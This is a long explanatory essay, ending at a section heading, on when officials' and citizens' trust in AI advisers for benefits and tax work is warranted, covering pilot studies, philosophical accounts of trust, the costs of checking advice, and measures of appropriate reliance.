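# Overreliance on AI advisers in public services: telling warranted trust from convenience and habit

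## AI advisers in government and the people who rely on them

An AI adviser is a computer system that gives an official or a citizen a recommendation, a score or an answer and leaves the decision to that person. Government agencies and the charities that work with them now use such systems in areas including benefits, tax and child protection. People can err by following an adviser when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). The OECD's *Behavioural science*, part of its guidance on AI in government, lists overreliance and the erosion of critical thinking among the long-term effects that may influence learning, judgement and professional integrity.

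Suppose a client over sixty who lives on Social Security wants to apply for food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps). The client asks a caseworker at a Los Angeles nonprofit whether the cost of getting to medical appointments is deductible. A deduction lowers the income that the agency counts, so it can raise the monthly benefit. The caseworker asks a chatbot while the client waits. The right answer is yes, but it would be no for a forty-year-old without a disability. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, used this question as an example in an experiment on how a chatbot's accuracy affects that of caseworkers.

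If the chatbot gives the wrong answer and the caseworker repeats it, the client leaves the cost off the form and may get less money for food than the rules allow. The caseworker loses nothing and will probably never hear about the mistake. An eligibility worker at a government agency, not the caseworker, later decides the claim from a form that already contains the mistake.

### Risk scores, assistants and public chatbots

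A risk score is a number or rank that a statistical model assigns to a case, and officials use it to decide which cases to examine. Some US states, for instance, use data to choose which SNAP cases a worker should review before the state pays benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation study, cites a June 2026 account of these "data-driven preauthorization reviews" as a promising practice. States have a financial reason to try them because they are due to start paying part of the cost of SNAP benefits, at a rate that depends on their payment errors. A farm bill that a Senate committee has sent to the full Senate would delay this change.

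Generative assistants use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to answer officials' questions in ordinary prose. Nava Labs, a division of a government technology company, built one for caseworkers who help people apply for benefits. It draws on vetted sources and links to them so that caseworkers can read further. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, though use fell as the pilot went on.

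Nonprofit caseworkers are in much the same position as officials, between public rules and the people those rules affect. Similar tools are being developed for the officials who apply the rules. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Code for America announced in May 2026 that it was working with the AI company Anthropic on tools to help eligibility staff interpret federal SNAP rules. Officials also use general-purpose products. The OECD describes a British case in which 6,000 government staff were using tools like ChatGPT.

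Chatbots for citizens answer questions directly, without an official in between. The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the site opens with a chat box, which answers questions about replacing a Social Security card or comparing Medicare plans and declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. The site's operators promise that every answer comes from official websites, with links, though Scribner warns that users may still need to check important information against those sources. By early 2027 the site is supposed to handle forms, applications and renewals as well. Britain has GOV.UK Chat, which the Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) describes as experimental, and Singapore began testing its own chatbot in August 2026.

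A government AI adviser can change without notice. Associated Press reporters questioned America.gov on its launch day and found that its answers changed while the president was still speaking at the event (ABC News, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements*, 2026). When asked again about the 2020 election, the site replied that it could not answer political questions. This change in what the site would discuss is little evidence about its accuracy on Medicare plans, but anyone who had formed a view of the site that morning had based it on a slightly different version.

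### Who can check, and who pays for a mistake

Checking advice takes time and effort, and much more for some people than for others. The caseworker in Los Angeles has training, colleagues and a policy manual, but the manual is hard to read. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot's replies averaged a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade, while the source manuals require college-level reading. An official with a risk score often has no rule to look up. If the score marks a case as likely to contain an error, the official can test it only by going through the case, and the score was meant to limit how many cases get that work.

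Citizens are worse placed than either. They may get a link to an official page, but they need to know enough to tell whether it covers their circumstances. In the medical-transport example, the answer depends on age and disability. Someone who does not know that has no reason to mention either or to be suspicious when the reply leaves them out.

Agencies sometimes leave citizens to check an AI adviser's answers. The Montana state agency CSI runs an AI assistant for the public, and its *Terms of Service* state that "you must independently verify all information provided by the Agent". The agency does not guarantee that the information is accurate, complete or up to date, and it disclaims liability. These are ordinary legal terms, but it is rather optimistic to expect users to verify everything, since a person who could readily do so would have little need to ask the assistant.

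Citizens also bear most of the harm from a mistake. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), a paper on checking welfare decisions against the law, notes that an error in a SNAP decision can leave an applicant without access to basic subsistence. It adds that in California the letter announcing the decision is often the only public justification of how the county applied the rules. If a client made a mistake on the form because of a chatbot's advice, the letter may not show this.

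A bank customer who gets bad advice can switch banks, but a SNAP applicant or a taxpayer has no rival agency to turn to. They can get advice elsewhere, from a charity or a commercial chatbot, but they cannot change who decides. They may not even be able to avoid the official AI adviser if the phone line is always busy. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that the agencies behind the chatbot say it does not replace helplines or officers. If a government keeps those alternatives working, people who choose the chatbot show at least some preference for it, but if the alternatives have declined, heavy use shows only that people needed something from the state.

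Citizens are not necessarily safe with an unaided official either. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, when the share of payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%. They argue that caseload pressure also damages accuracy and consistency, creating a "benefits roulette" in which the outcome may depend more on who handles the claim than on its facts. Current AI systems are also far from perfect at this kind of work. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well models help people navigate SNAP, the top model on 12 October 2026 was Claude Opus 5, with 76.93%. These figures do not allow a direct comparison between officials and AI, but they suggest that it would be unwise either to follow every AI answer or to ignore them all.

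### Use, reliance, trust and dependence

Use, reliance, trust and dependence need to be distinguished, though ordinary speech often treats them as the same thing. Use means consulting the adviser at all. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on its advice. Trust is the attitude of expecting the adviser to do what one relies on it for, while being exposed to harm if it does not. Dependence is a state in which a person or agency can no longer do the task acceptably without the adviser.

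The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Some writers had treated trust as a belief, others as an intention or a behaviour. To reconcile these definitions, Lee and See used a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance, including workload, lack of time and operators' confidence in their own ability.

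A clerk who distrusts a risk score but follows it under orders relies on it without trusting it. Australia has a similar case, in which assessors use a digital application, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to assess older people for aged care. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in October 2026 that assessors cannot change the automated result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. A Senate committee wants the law changed so that assessors can override the tool. It found that flawed scoring causes severe delays in care, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). Strictly speaking, a system whose result the assessor cannot change is not an adviser,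 because it leaves the assessor nothing to decide. But a manager's orders can leave staff little room to depart from a real adviser's scores, and the agency's records would then show near-perfect agreement from staff who think the scores are poor.

Officials can also trust an AI adviser without relying on it. A tax officer may think highly of an assistant but still answer from memory because a caller is waiting and typing the question takes too long. Using an adviser without relying on it is more common than it sounds. For example, a caseworker may read the chatbot's suggestion, then open the manual and follow that. An experienced official who accepts most of an adviser's suggestions may depend on it very little, if she could do the work just as well without it. Her agency might still be dependent on it if most of her colleagues have never done the job any other way.

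People overrely or underrely on particular pieces of advice. In the medical-transport example, a caseworker who accepts a mistaken "no" for the older client overrelies, and one who rejects a correct "yes" underrelies. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with a chatbot's help. Participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was correct and less accurate when it was incorrect. A survey that finds high trust therefore doesn't show whether that trust helps or harms, which depends on how often the adviser is right and on whether people can tell when it isn't.

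An AI adviser that is right nineteen times in twenty will mislead even a sensible user who follows it the other time. This counts as overreliance because the user followed wrong advice, whether or not they had good reason to trust it.

### Cockpits, control rooms and benefits offices

Researchers studied these errors in aviation and industrial automation long before chatbots existed. Lee and See describe Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and losing part of their benefit.

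In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and attributed monitoring failures and biased decisions to it. They called neglect or underuse "disuse" and attributed much of it to false alarms, which become more common when designers ignore how rare the problem they want to detect is. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 benefit cases contain an error, and that a risk-scoring model flags 45 of them along with 95 of the 950 sound cases. About two in three of its 140 flags are then false. After a few weeks of checking them, an official may well stop taking the flags seriously, including the 45 that are correct.

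They also used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how people will then perform, leaving people to do whatever the machine cannot. Such abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An error that looks like a clerk's carelessness may therefore have begun with a decision about design or staffing, and the Australian assessors, at least, did not choose their own position.

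The older research applies only partly to public services. A pilot who relies on bad advice is also at risk from it, and a grounded ship is hard to overlook. In a benefits office, bad advice often harms someone other than the person who relied on it, and the only visible sign may be a smaller payment. People can learn from experience to correct misplaced trust only if they find out about mistakes, and many mistakes in public services probably never come to light.

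Suppose two caseworkers use the same chatbot and follow its advice equally often over a month. One has checked enough of its answers to know how well it performs on similar questions, and would stop following it if it got worse. The other follows it because the answer is already on the screen and the client is waiting. The agency's log would show the same rate of agreement for both, so the agency would need other evidence to show that the first caseworker is justified in following the advice and the second is not. This is a practical concern because, in the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, the rate at which caseworkers followed the chatbot did not differ significantly with its quality.

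## What makes trust in an adviser warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust as warranted when the adviser's trustworthiness causes it. This distinguishes between two caseworkers who follow the same chatbot equally often when only one has checked its answers. Only that caseworker would be likely to stop following the chatbot if it got worse.

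### Trust as belief in a contract

Jacovi and colleagues start from a common account of trust between people, in which one person believes that another will act in their interest and accepts being vulnerable to what the other does. Trust therefore involves risk, which means the user must think a bad outcome is possible and mind if it happens. In a benefits office, a wrong answer from a chatbot usually costs the client money but does not harm the caseworker. The caseworker still takes a risk in this sense if they care whether the client gets the right amount. A caseworker who doesn't care can rely on the chatbot but, on this account, does not trust it.

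Jacovi and colleagues see all trust in AI as trust that it will keep some "contract", meaning a specific thing the user expects of it, such as giving correct answers or protecting privacy. An adviser is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep it, so the same tax chatbot might be trustworthy about filing deadlines but not about foreign income. They want developers to state these contracts openly, because users will otherwise assume some that nobody has agreed to. The Montana agency that disclaims the accuracy of its assistant has, in effect, refused the contract that most of its users probably have in mind.

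Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a model to be correct really means trusting that one can tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones. In an example similar to theirs, a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than chance. Users then learn that it is nearly always right about applicants with steady wages and nearly always wrong about the self-employed. They can now trust it on wage earners, although its overall accuracy has not changed.

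They explain the causal part of the definition with an example about interfaces. A project with a large budget tends to produce both an accurate model and an attractive interface. If people trust the model because of its interface, making its predictions worse would not change their trust, so the trust is unwarranted. If they trust it because of its performance, a change in performance could change their trust, which researchers can test by altering the tool and measuring trust again. Distrust can also be unwarranted, as when an official ignores a good risk score because she dislikes computers, and this may harm claimants as much as excessive trust would.

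An adviser's trustworthiness can lead people to trust it in two ways. Jacovi and colleagues call one of these intrinsic trust, which people develop when they see how an adviser reaches its answers and find that the process matches their own idea of good reasoning. A caseworker might develop it when a chatbot explains that a client can deduct the cost of transport to medical appointments because the client is over sixty, older clients can deduct medical costs, and transport counts as one. For this trust to be warranted, the explanation has to reflect how the system really works, and the user must already have some idea of what a good answer would take into account. A caseworker who has never heard of the deduction could understand the explanation and still be unable to judge whether it is right.

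Extrinsic trust comes from results: a record of correct answers in use, a score on test cases, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. It is warranted only if the evaluation uses cases like those the user will bring and an adviser that cannot keep the contract would fail. A high score on simple questions about office hours does little to warrant trust in the adviser's answers about an unusual household's deductions.

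### Good reasons and trustworthy advisers

Trust in an adviser can be warranted in two senses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is justified if it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. Someone who has good evidence for trusting a swindler has justified trust that is not well-grounded, and the reverse is true of someone who trusts an honest stranger on a blind guess. This distinction is useful for AI advisers, even though philosophers mostly write about trust between people and many of them think that we can only rely on machines, not trust them, because a machine has no goodwill and cannot betray anyone.

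Internalists hold that people must have access to the reasons that make their trust rational, while externalists also accept trust that a reliable process formed and sustains, even if the person could not describe that process. The externalist view seems adequate for a citizen asking about a deadline. But officials may have to defend a decision to the person it affects, and it would be a poor defence to say only that they have a reliable feel for the software.

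A newer account, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, comes closer to the causal definition. On this account, trust is successful if the trusted party does what it was supposed to do, competent if it comes from a reliable ability to trust well, and "apt" only if it succeeds because of that ability. This account emphasizes the user's skill, while Jacovi and colleagues emphasize the adviser's quality, but both rule out trust that turns out well only by luck.

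### Four users

Suppose a tax officer reads a developer's test results before using its assistant. She checks that the test questions resemble her own and reads that the assistant got 97% of them right. The developer made the results up. Her trust is justified but not well-grounded. It is also unwarranted on the causal definition, because the developer would have reported 97% however bad the assistant was. Even careful staff can therefore place unwarranted trust in an assistant, so a manager who finds such trust should not assume that they are to blame for it.

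Honest evidence can also mislead an officer. Suppose she tests 20 answers herself and all are right. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten, about 12% of officers who ran this test would see no errors and come to trust it too much. Their trust would still respond to accuracy, because a much worse assistant would almost certainly have failed. Such trust is hard to classify as simply warranted or unwarranted, and Jacovi and colleagues concede that this division is unrealistic because trust comes in degrees.

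If a citizen trusts an excellent government chatbot because it has an official crest, his trust is well-grounded but not justified. Jacovi and colleagues would call it unwarranted even if the chatbot never gave him a bad answer. This matters because chatbots change, as America.gov did on its first day, and the crest would look the same if the answers got worse. A crest could still be good evidence if the government tested its chatbots and withdrew the bad ones. His trust would then depend on the chatbots' quality through the government's checks, whether or not he knew about them.

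A caseworker who relies on a colleague's audit has stronger grounds for trust. Suppose the colleague compared 200 of the chatbot's answers with the manual last month and told the team that the chatbot did well. Jacovi and colleagues call the caseworker's trust extrinsic trust "by proxy". It is warranted as long as the colleague would have found and reported any serious problems. The caseworker need not know how the audit worked, but she needs some reason to think her colleague competent, which is a matter of ordinary trust between people.

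*Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) defends this kind of second-hand confidence. It builds on John Hardwig's observation that no member of a large scientific collaboration can check every part of the work. Kappel argues that people can gain knowledge through a disposition to believe a source, even if they don't reason their way to that belief each time, as long as the disposition is discriminating and yields to contrary evidence. The caseworker meets this standard if she would not take just anyone's word about the chatbot and would reconsider if she heard that the developer had replaced the model. If nobody tells her about the replacement, she will be relying on an audit of the old model.

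An adviser's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular kind of question. Suppose an agency tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions about deductions, of which 900 concern households with no older or disabled member and 100 concern households with one. The chatbot gets 873 of the 900 right (97%) but only 60 of the 100, so its overall accuracy is 93.3%. That figure gives a caseworker good reason to trust the chatbot on a question picked at random, but not when a client over sixty asks about medical transport, because the chatbot gets two in five questions about such households wrong.

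The caseworker's trust is warranted if the contract is that the chatbot will answer most questions correctly, but not if the contract is that it will be right about older clients. If its accuracy for older and disabled clients fell from 60% to 40%, its overall accuracy would drop only to 91.3%, and she would hardly trust it less. She may have done nothing wrong, since nobody gave her the separate figures. The agency has less of an excuse because it has the test results and could publish them by group.

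### The case against convenience and habit

The causal definition supports a short argument that trust is unwarranted when it comes from convenience or habit:

1. Trust in an adviser is warranted only if it depends on the adviser's trustworthiness for the task, so that it would change if the trustworthiness changed.
2. An adviser can stay just as convenient, and the habit of using it just as strong, after its accuracy has fallen.
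3. So trust that comes only from convenience or habit would stay the same if accuracy fell.
4. Such trust is therefore unwarranted.

The conclusion follows if the first two premises are true, but it is narrow. It does not imply that the adviser is inaccurate or that people should stop using it. It does not apply to people who follow an adviser for convenience but think it mediocre, because they rely on it without much trust. It also applies only to trust with no other support, and most users probably have mixed motives.

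An adviser's convenience is better evidence of its accuracy when users find out about its mistakes. A navigation app that is often wrong soon becomes a nuisance, because its users end up in the wrong street. But a caseworker in a benefits office seldom hears about a chatbot's mistakes, so the chatbot can often be wrong and still be quick and pleasant to use.

A more serious objection is that how trust began does not settle whether it is justified now. A caseworker may have started using the chatbot because it was quick, but since then she has looked up 200 of its answers for other reasons and found nearly all of them right. Her original motive should not count against her trust now. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, likewise warns against confusing what trust is with the basis on which someone came to trust.

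The first premise is about what trust depends on now, so the objection defeats only a cruder version of the argument, in which trust that began badly can never become warranted. If the caseworker would trust the chatbot less after a run of bad answers, her trust is warranted, however it began. Baier's test, which is whether trust would survive the discovery of what keeps it going, also concerns present causes. Trust can also lose its warrant, as when an official begins with a careful audit but five years later follows the tool only because she always has. Having good evidence on file is not enough, because if she would go on trusting the tool whatever the file contained, the evidence is not why she trusts it.

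A different objection comes from Nguyen's own account, in which trusting something means relying on it while putting its reliability out of mind. Novice climbers may know that ropes hardly ever break and still worry halfway up a wall. One training method has them jump off repeatedly, and they trust the rope only once falling bores them. Nguyen argues that people need this attitude because their attention is limited and they can't question everything, and that trust saves effort by removing checks. Other philosophers have also noticed that monitoring can destroy trust. If trust means not checking, requiring trust to follow an adviser's accuracy may seem incoherent.

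People can check an adviser's overall reliability and still trust its individual answers. Nguyen allows that a psychologist who studies the failings of human memory can still trust her own, as long as she acts on particular memories without questioning them. Similarly, a caseworker could accept a chatbot's answers without questioning each one while her agency tests a sample every month and tells her the results. Preparing for mistakes is also compatible with trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who lend a teenager the car and buy extra insurance, which limits the damage from a crash without spying on the driver. A quick way for claimants to correct errors would likewise limit the harm from a chatbot's mistakes.

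Nguyen describes trust as resistant, meaning that once someone trusts, it takes stronger evidence to reopen the question than it would have taken to raise a doubt beforehand. An official who trusts an adviser in this way will be slow to react when it gets worse. Nguyen recognises this danger and describes a "technologically gullible" person who builds every new tool into their thinking, even though its makers can change it without that person's knowledge. This is a good reason to leave the monitoring to someone who is not also serving clients.

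### When it makes sense not to check

It can also be perfectly rational to skip a check. Let *p* be the chance that a piece of advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* the cost of checking. A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check costs £5 of an official's time and finds 80% of errors, and a missed error costs £200. If the adviser is wrong 10% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 0.10 × 0.8 × £200 = £16, so the official should do it. If the adviser is wrong 1% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of only £1.60, which is £3.40 less than it costs. Over 1,000 cases at the 1% rate, checking every case would cost £5,000 and reduce losses from £2,000 to £400. Checking saves money only when the error rate is above £5 ÷ (0.8 × £200), or just over 3%.

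Checking an adviser too much is also a mistake, and in a public office it takes time away from other people's cases. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tests how well AI models judge when to rely on imperfect partners. Skipping verification was the best choice in 32 of its scenarios, and testing was best in the other 42. In one of those 32, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran it.

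The formula treats a check as all or nothing, but people can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice. In its main example, a checker takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, a repair takes ten minutes, and a missed error later takes up 600 minutes of someone's time. Checking then saves time overall only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, the best checking time grows slowly, from about four minutes when 2% of drafts are wrong to about twelve when 10% are.

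In both situations, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because people sensibly check less as the adviser improves. An agency that buys a better adviser might therefore save its staff a good deal of time without reducing the number of mistakes that reach claimants, until the adviser is good enough for staff to stop checking altogether. This result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, and he reports that it fails under some other assumptions. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a more accurate tool will lead to more accurate decisions.

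All of this assumes that the official knows the error rate. Lijo calculates how much time she loses if she is wrong about it. In his example, an official who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per task, counting the later consequences of the mistakes, provided errors are common enough that she still does some checking. One who believes they are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes. Lijo also ran a small experiment with an AI reviewer. When he told the reviewer that a drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but it illustrates how a false belief about accuracy can do harm by making a check seem pointless.

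People have to learn an adviser's error rate by checking its answers. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the 3% break-even rate in the example above, an official would need to audit about 95 answers thoroughly and find no errors. Few officials will do this alone, but an agency can do it once for everybody. The agency would also need a separate audit for any group that the adviser might serve badly. If a tenth of clients are older or disabled, a random sample of 95 will include only about nine or ten of them, far too few to show that the adviser is safe for them.

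Some checks are also worth doing because they show whether the adviser is still reliable. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often people should confirm the steps of an AI agent, observes that as errors become rarer, the main value of checking shifts from catching them to keeping users' trust calibrated. The simple formula omits this benefit. An official who followed it would never check a 99% accurate adviser, so she would not find out if its accuracy fell to 90%.

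The formula also ignores that the person who makes the check is not the person who suffers the loss, which matters more in public services than in most places. An official who skips a check saves £5 of her time, but if the advice is wrong, the claimant loses £200. Suppose a mistake causes the official only embarrassment, equivalent to a £2 loss. Even if the adviser were always wrong, a check would save her 0.8 × £2 = £1.60, which is less than the £5 of time it takes, so she will never check if she considers only her own costs.

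*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict through a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. The worker can gain from delegating while the institution loses, even if the worker has no bias or false belief about the AI. A small difference in how good two workers are at checking can mean that one verifies carefully and the other not at all. A better AI can even make some workers' results worse for the institution, because it leads them to delegate too much. In a benefits office, the claimant is a third party who may lose more than the agency, since an agency that underpays someone may lose no money itself.

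So trust that comes from convenience alone is not warranted, even when skipping a check is rational. Convenience enters the formula as the cost *c*, and saving time is a good reason to skip a check when errors are rare or harmless, but it is not evidence that they are. An official whose trust is warranted would start checking again if she learned that the error rate had risen to 10%. She would also count the claimant's £200 when deciding, though fairness requires this more than trust does.

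### Whether designers should aim at trust

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, question whether designers should focus on matching trust to trustworthiness. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. A decision tool correctly identifies the shorter path, and the hiker takes it. The path has no trees for shelter, so the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was accurate and the hiker's trust in it was well placed, but those facts are little help in judging whether the decision was good. Perhaps the hiker should have waited, turned back or asked somebody with more experience.

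Benk and Sokol conclude that trusting an AI is only one way of dealing with uncertainty, alongside following a rule or proceeding in small steps. They accept calibrated trust as a goal for "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, but not for "large-world" problems, where people may not know the options or even what they want. In such cases there may be no correct answer to compare the advice with, and the AI may change the user's goals. They would rather have AI help people work out what the decision is about.

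In child protection, a risk score might predict accurately whether a family will be the subject of another report within two years. But whether to take a child into care also depends on what support might help the family and how to weigh different kinds of harm. A social worker could therefore trust the score exactly as much as its accuracy warrants and still make a bad decision.

Much of benefits and tax work, however, is closer to a small world, because the law defines the options and usually the right answer. Whether a client over sixty can deduct the cost of medical transport does not depend on anyone's preferences. Matching trust to accuracy remains a sensible goal for such questions, and Benk and Sokol do not deny this.

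The contract idea also answers part of Benk and Sokol's objection about the harder cases. The hiker's tool met its contract to find the shorter path, but the hiker needed one about getting home safely. A social worker can trust a score to predict further reports without trusting it to decide what should happen to a child. Benk and Sokol could fairly respond that in a large-world problem people often don't know in advance which contract they need. But trust would still matter if an AI helped the social worker frame the decision. It might leave out an option, such as placing the child with a grandparent, and she would be relying on it for something much harder to check than a prediction.

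## How to measure whether reliance matches accuracy

To judge whether an official relies on an AI adviser as much as its accuracy warrants, an agency needs to know whether each piece of advice was right, what the official would have decided without it, and what she finally decided. Agencies and researchers often collect only some of this information, which can make good and bad reliance look alike.

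### Questionnaires, agreement rates and final accuracy

Researchers usually measure trust in AI with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications do so. The study tested the most popular questionnaire, which has seven statements about trust and five about distrust, on 1,485 people who had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. Researchers often reverse the distrust answers and average all twelve into one score. The data did not support a single score and fitted better with trust and distrust as two separate attitudes. On a single score, a caseworker who strongly trusts a chatbot but is also very wary of it looks the same as one who feels neither.

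People's accounts of their reliance are a poor guide to what they do, so a better questionnaire would not solve the problem. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system tended to follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, meaning their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even people who describe their reliance accurately may be relying on wrong answers.

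Agreement rates (100% minus the override rate) record behaviour, but people often agree with advice they did not need. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person who accepts correct advice may have recognised that it was correct or may already have had the same answer. On easy cases, an official and a decent adviser will agree most of the time even if the official never reads the advice.

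How often an official agrees with an adviser is also a poor measure of how good the decisions are. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an adviser that is right in seven of ten yes-or-no cases. An official who follows seven recommendations and rejects three gets all ten cases right if the three she rejects are the wrong ones. If she follows all three wrong recommendations and rejects three correct ones, she gets four right.

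Counting correct decisions isn't enough to show whether people rely on advice appropriately because, as Schoeffer and colleagues argue, accuracy can rise just because people follow more advice. With the same adviser, someone who follows half its recommendations at random will get about 50% of cases right, and someone who follows nine in ten at random will get about 66%. A training course that produced this change would look successful, though nobody on it had learned when the adviser was likely to be wrong.

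### Asking for an answer first

Psychologists who study how people take advice from one another avoid the overlap problem by asking a person to answer alone, then showing the advice, then asking for a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used this two-step design with 249 people, who answered multiple-choice logic questions with help from an AI system that was right two times in three. People who overestimated their own performance relied on the system less, which a survey of their trust might not have revealed.

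The design makes several measures possible:

- *Agreement fraction*: final answers that match the advice, divided by all answers. (This one needs no first answer.)
- *Switch fraction*: answers that the person changed to match the advice, divided by all first answers that differed from it.
- *Weight of advice*, for numerical answers: the distance from the first answer to the final one, divided by the distance from the first answer to the advice.
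- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases with a wrong first answer and right advice, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice, the share in which the person holds firm.

Suppose an official first estimates a household's monthly medical costs at $200, the adviser suggests $300, and she settles on $260. She has moved $60 of the $100 between her estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.6. Neither this measure nor the switch fraction shows whether her move was sensible, because neither depends on whether the advice was right.

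The two relative measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced take account of the person's first answer. They leave out every case in which that answer and the advice agree. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on herself or on the adviser. If she drops an answer that the adviser has just confirmed, she is hardly relying on either.

### Two officials with the same score

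Suppose three officials, Anna, Ben and Carla, answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about eligibility. Before seeing any advice, they all give the same answers:

- On 52 questions, the officials and the adviser are both right.
- On 8, the officials are right and the adviser is wrong.
- On 33, the officials are wrong and the adviser is right.
- On 7, both are wrong.

Each official would score 60 unaided, and the adviser alone would score 85. The adviser disagrees with the officials on 41 questions. Anna always follows it, Carla never does, and Ben decides case by case. When Ben and the adviser disagree, he switches to its answer in 27 of the 33 cases where it is right and keeps his own in 6 of the 8 where it is wrong. Including the 52 questions that he and the adviser both get right, he scores 52 + 27 + 6 = 85.

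| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Agreement fraction | 100% | 88% | 59% |
| Switch fraction | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| Relative AI reliance | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Score after a rule change | 60 | about 74 | 60 |

Carla agrees with the adviser 59 times without ever relying on it. Anna and Ben have the same final score, and Ben's agreement fraction is only slightly lower than Anna's. Only the relative measures show that Ben can often tell good advice from bad.

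The difference matters when the adviser gets worse. Suppose a rule change alters the four counts to 36, 24, 24 and 16. The officials would still score 60 unaided, but the adviser's score would fall from 85 to 60, and Anna's would fall with it. If Ben switches and holds firm at the same rates as before, he scores 36 + (0.82 × 24) + (0.75 × 24), or about 74. He also follows the adviser in about 53% of disagreements instead of 71%, even if nobody has told him that its accuracy has fallen. This probably overstates Ben's score, because a rule change that makes the adviser less accurate might well make him less accurate too.

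Someone who switches to the AI's advice in 70% of disagreements, whether or not the advice is good, will tend to have a relative AI reliance of 0.7 and a relative self-reliance of 0.3. For anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, the two figures add up to about 1, as Anna's and Carla's do. Ben's add up to 1.57. A rise in one figure alone therefore doesn't show that people have become better at telling good advice from bad. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed the important features of a case. But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, so people may simply have switched more often.

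A single score that pools right and wrong advice doesn't show whether people can spot the wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet the explanations did not measurably help participants spot bad advice. Participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

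The relative measures can also be imprecise because they rest on few cases. Ben's 0.75 comes from only eight, so his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. In the experiment by He and colleagues, each batch of six questions contained two pieces of wrong advice, so a participant had at most two chances per batch to show self-reliance. Better advisers give wrong advice less often, so an agency with a very good one would need many ordinary cases, or some deliberately planted errors, to find out whether staff can catch its mistakes.

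Both relative measures also exclude the seven questions that everyone gets wrong. That makes sense if the aim is to isolate the influence of advice, but the claimants in those cases still lose money. An official who might have looked up a doubtful answer may not bother once the adviser has confirmed it.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

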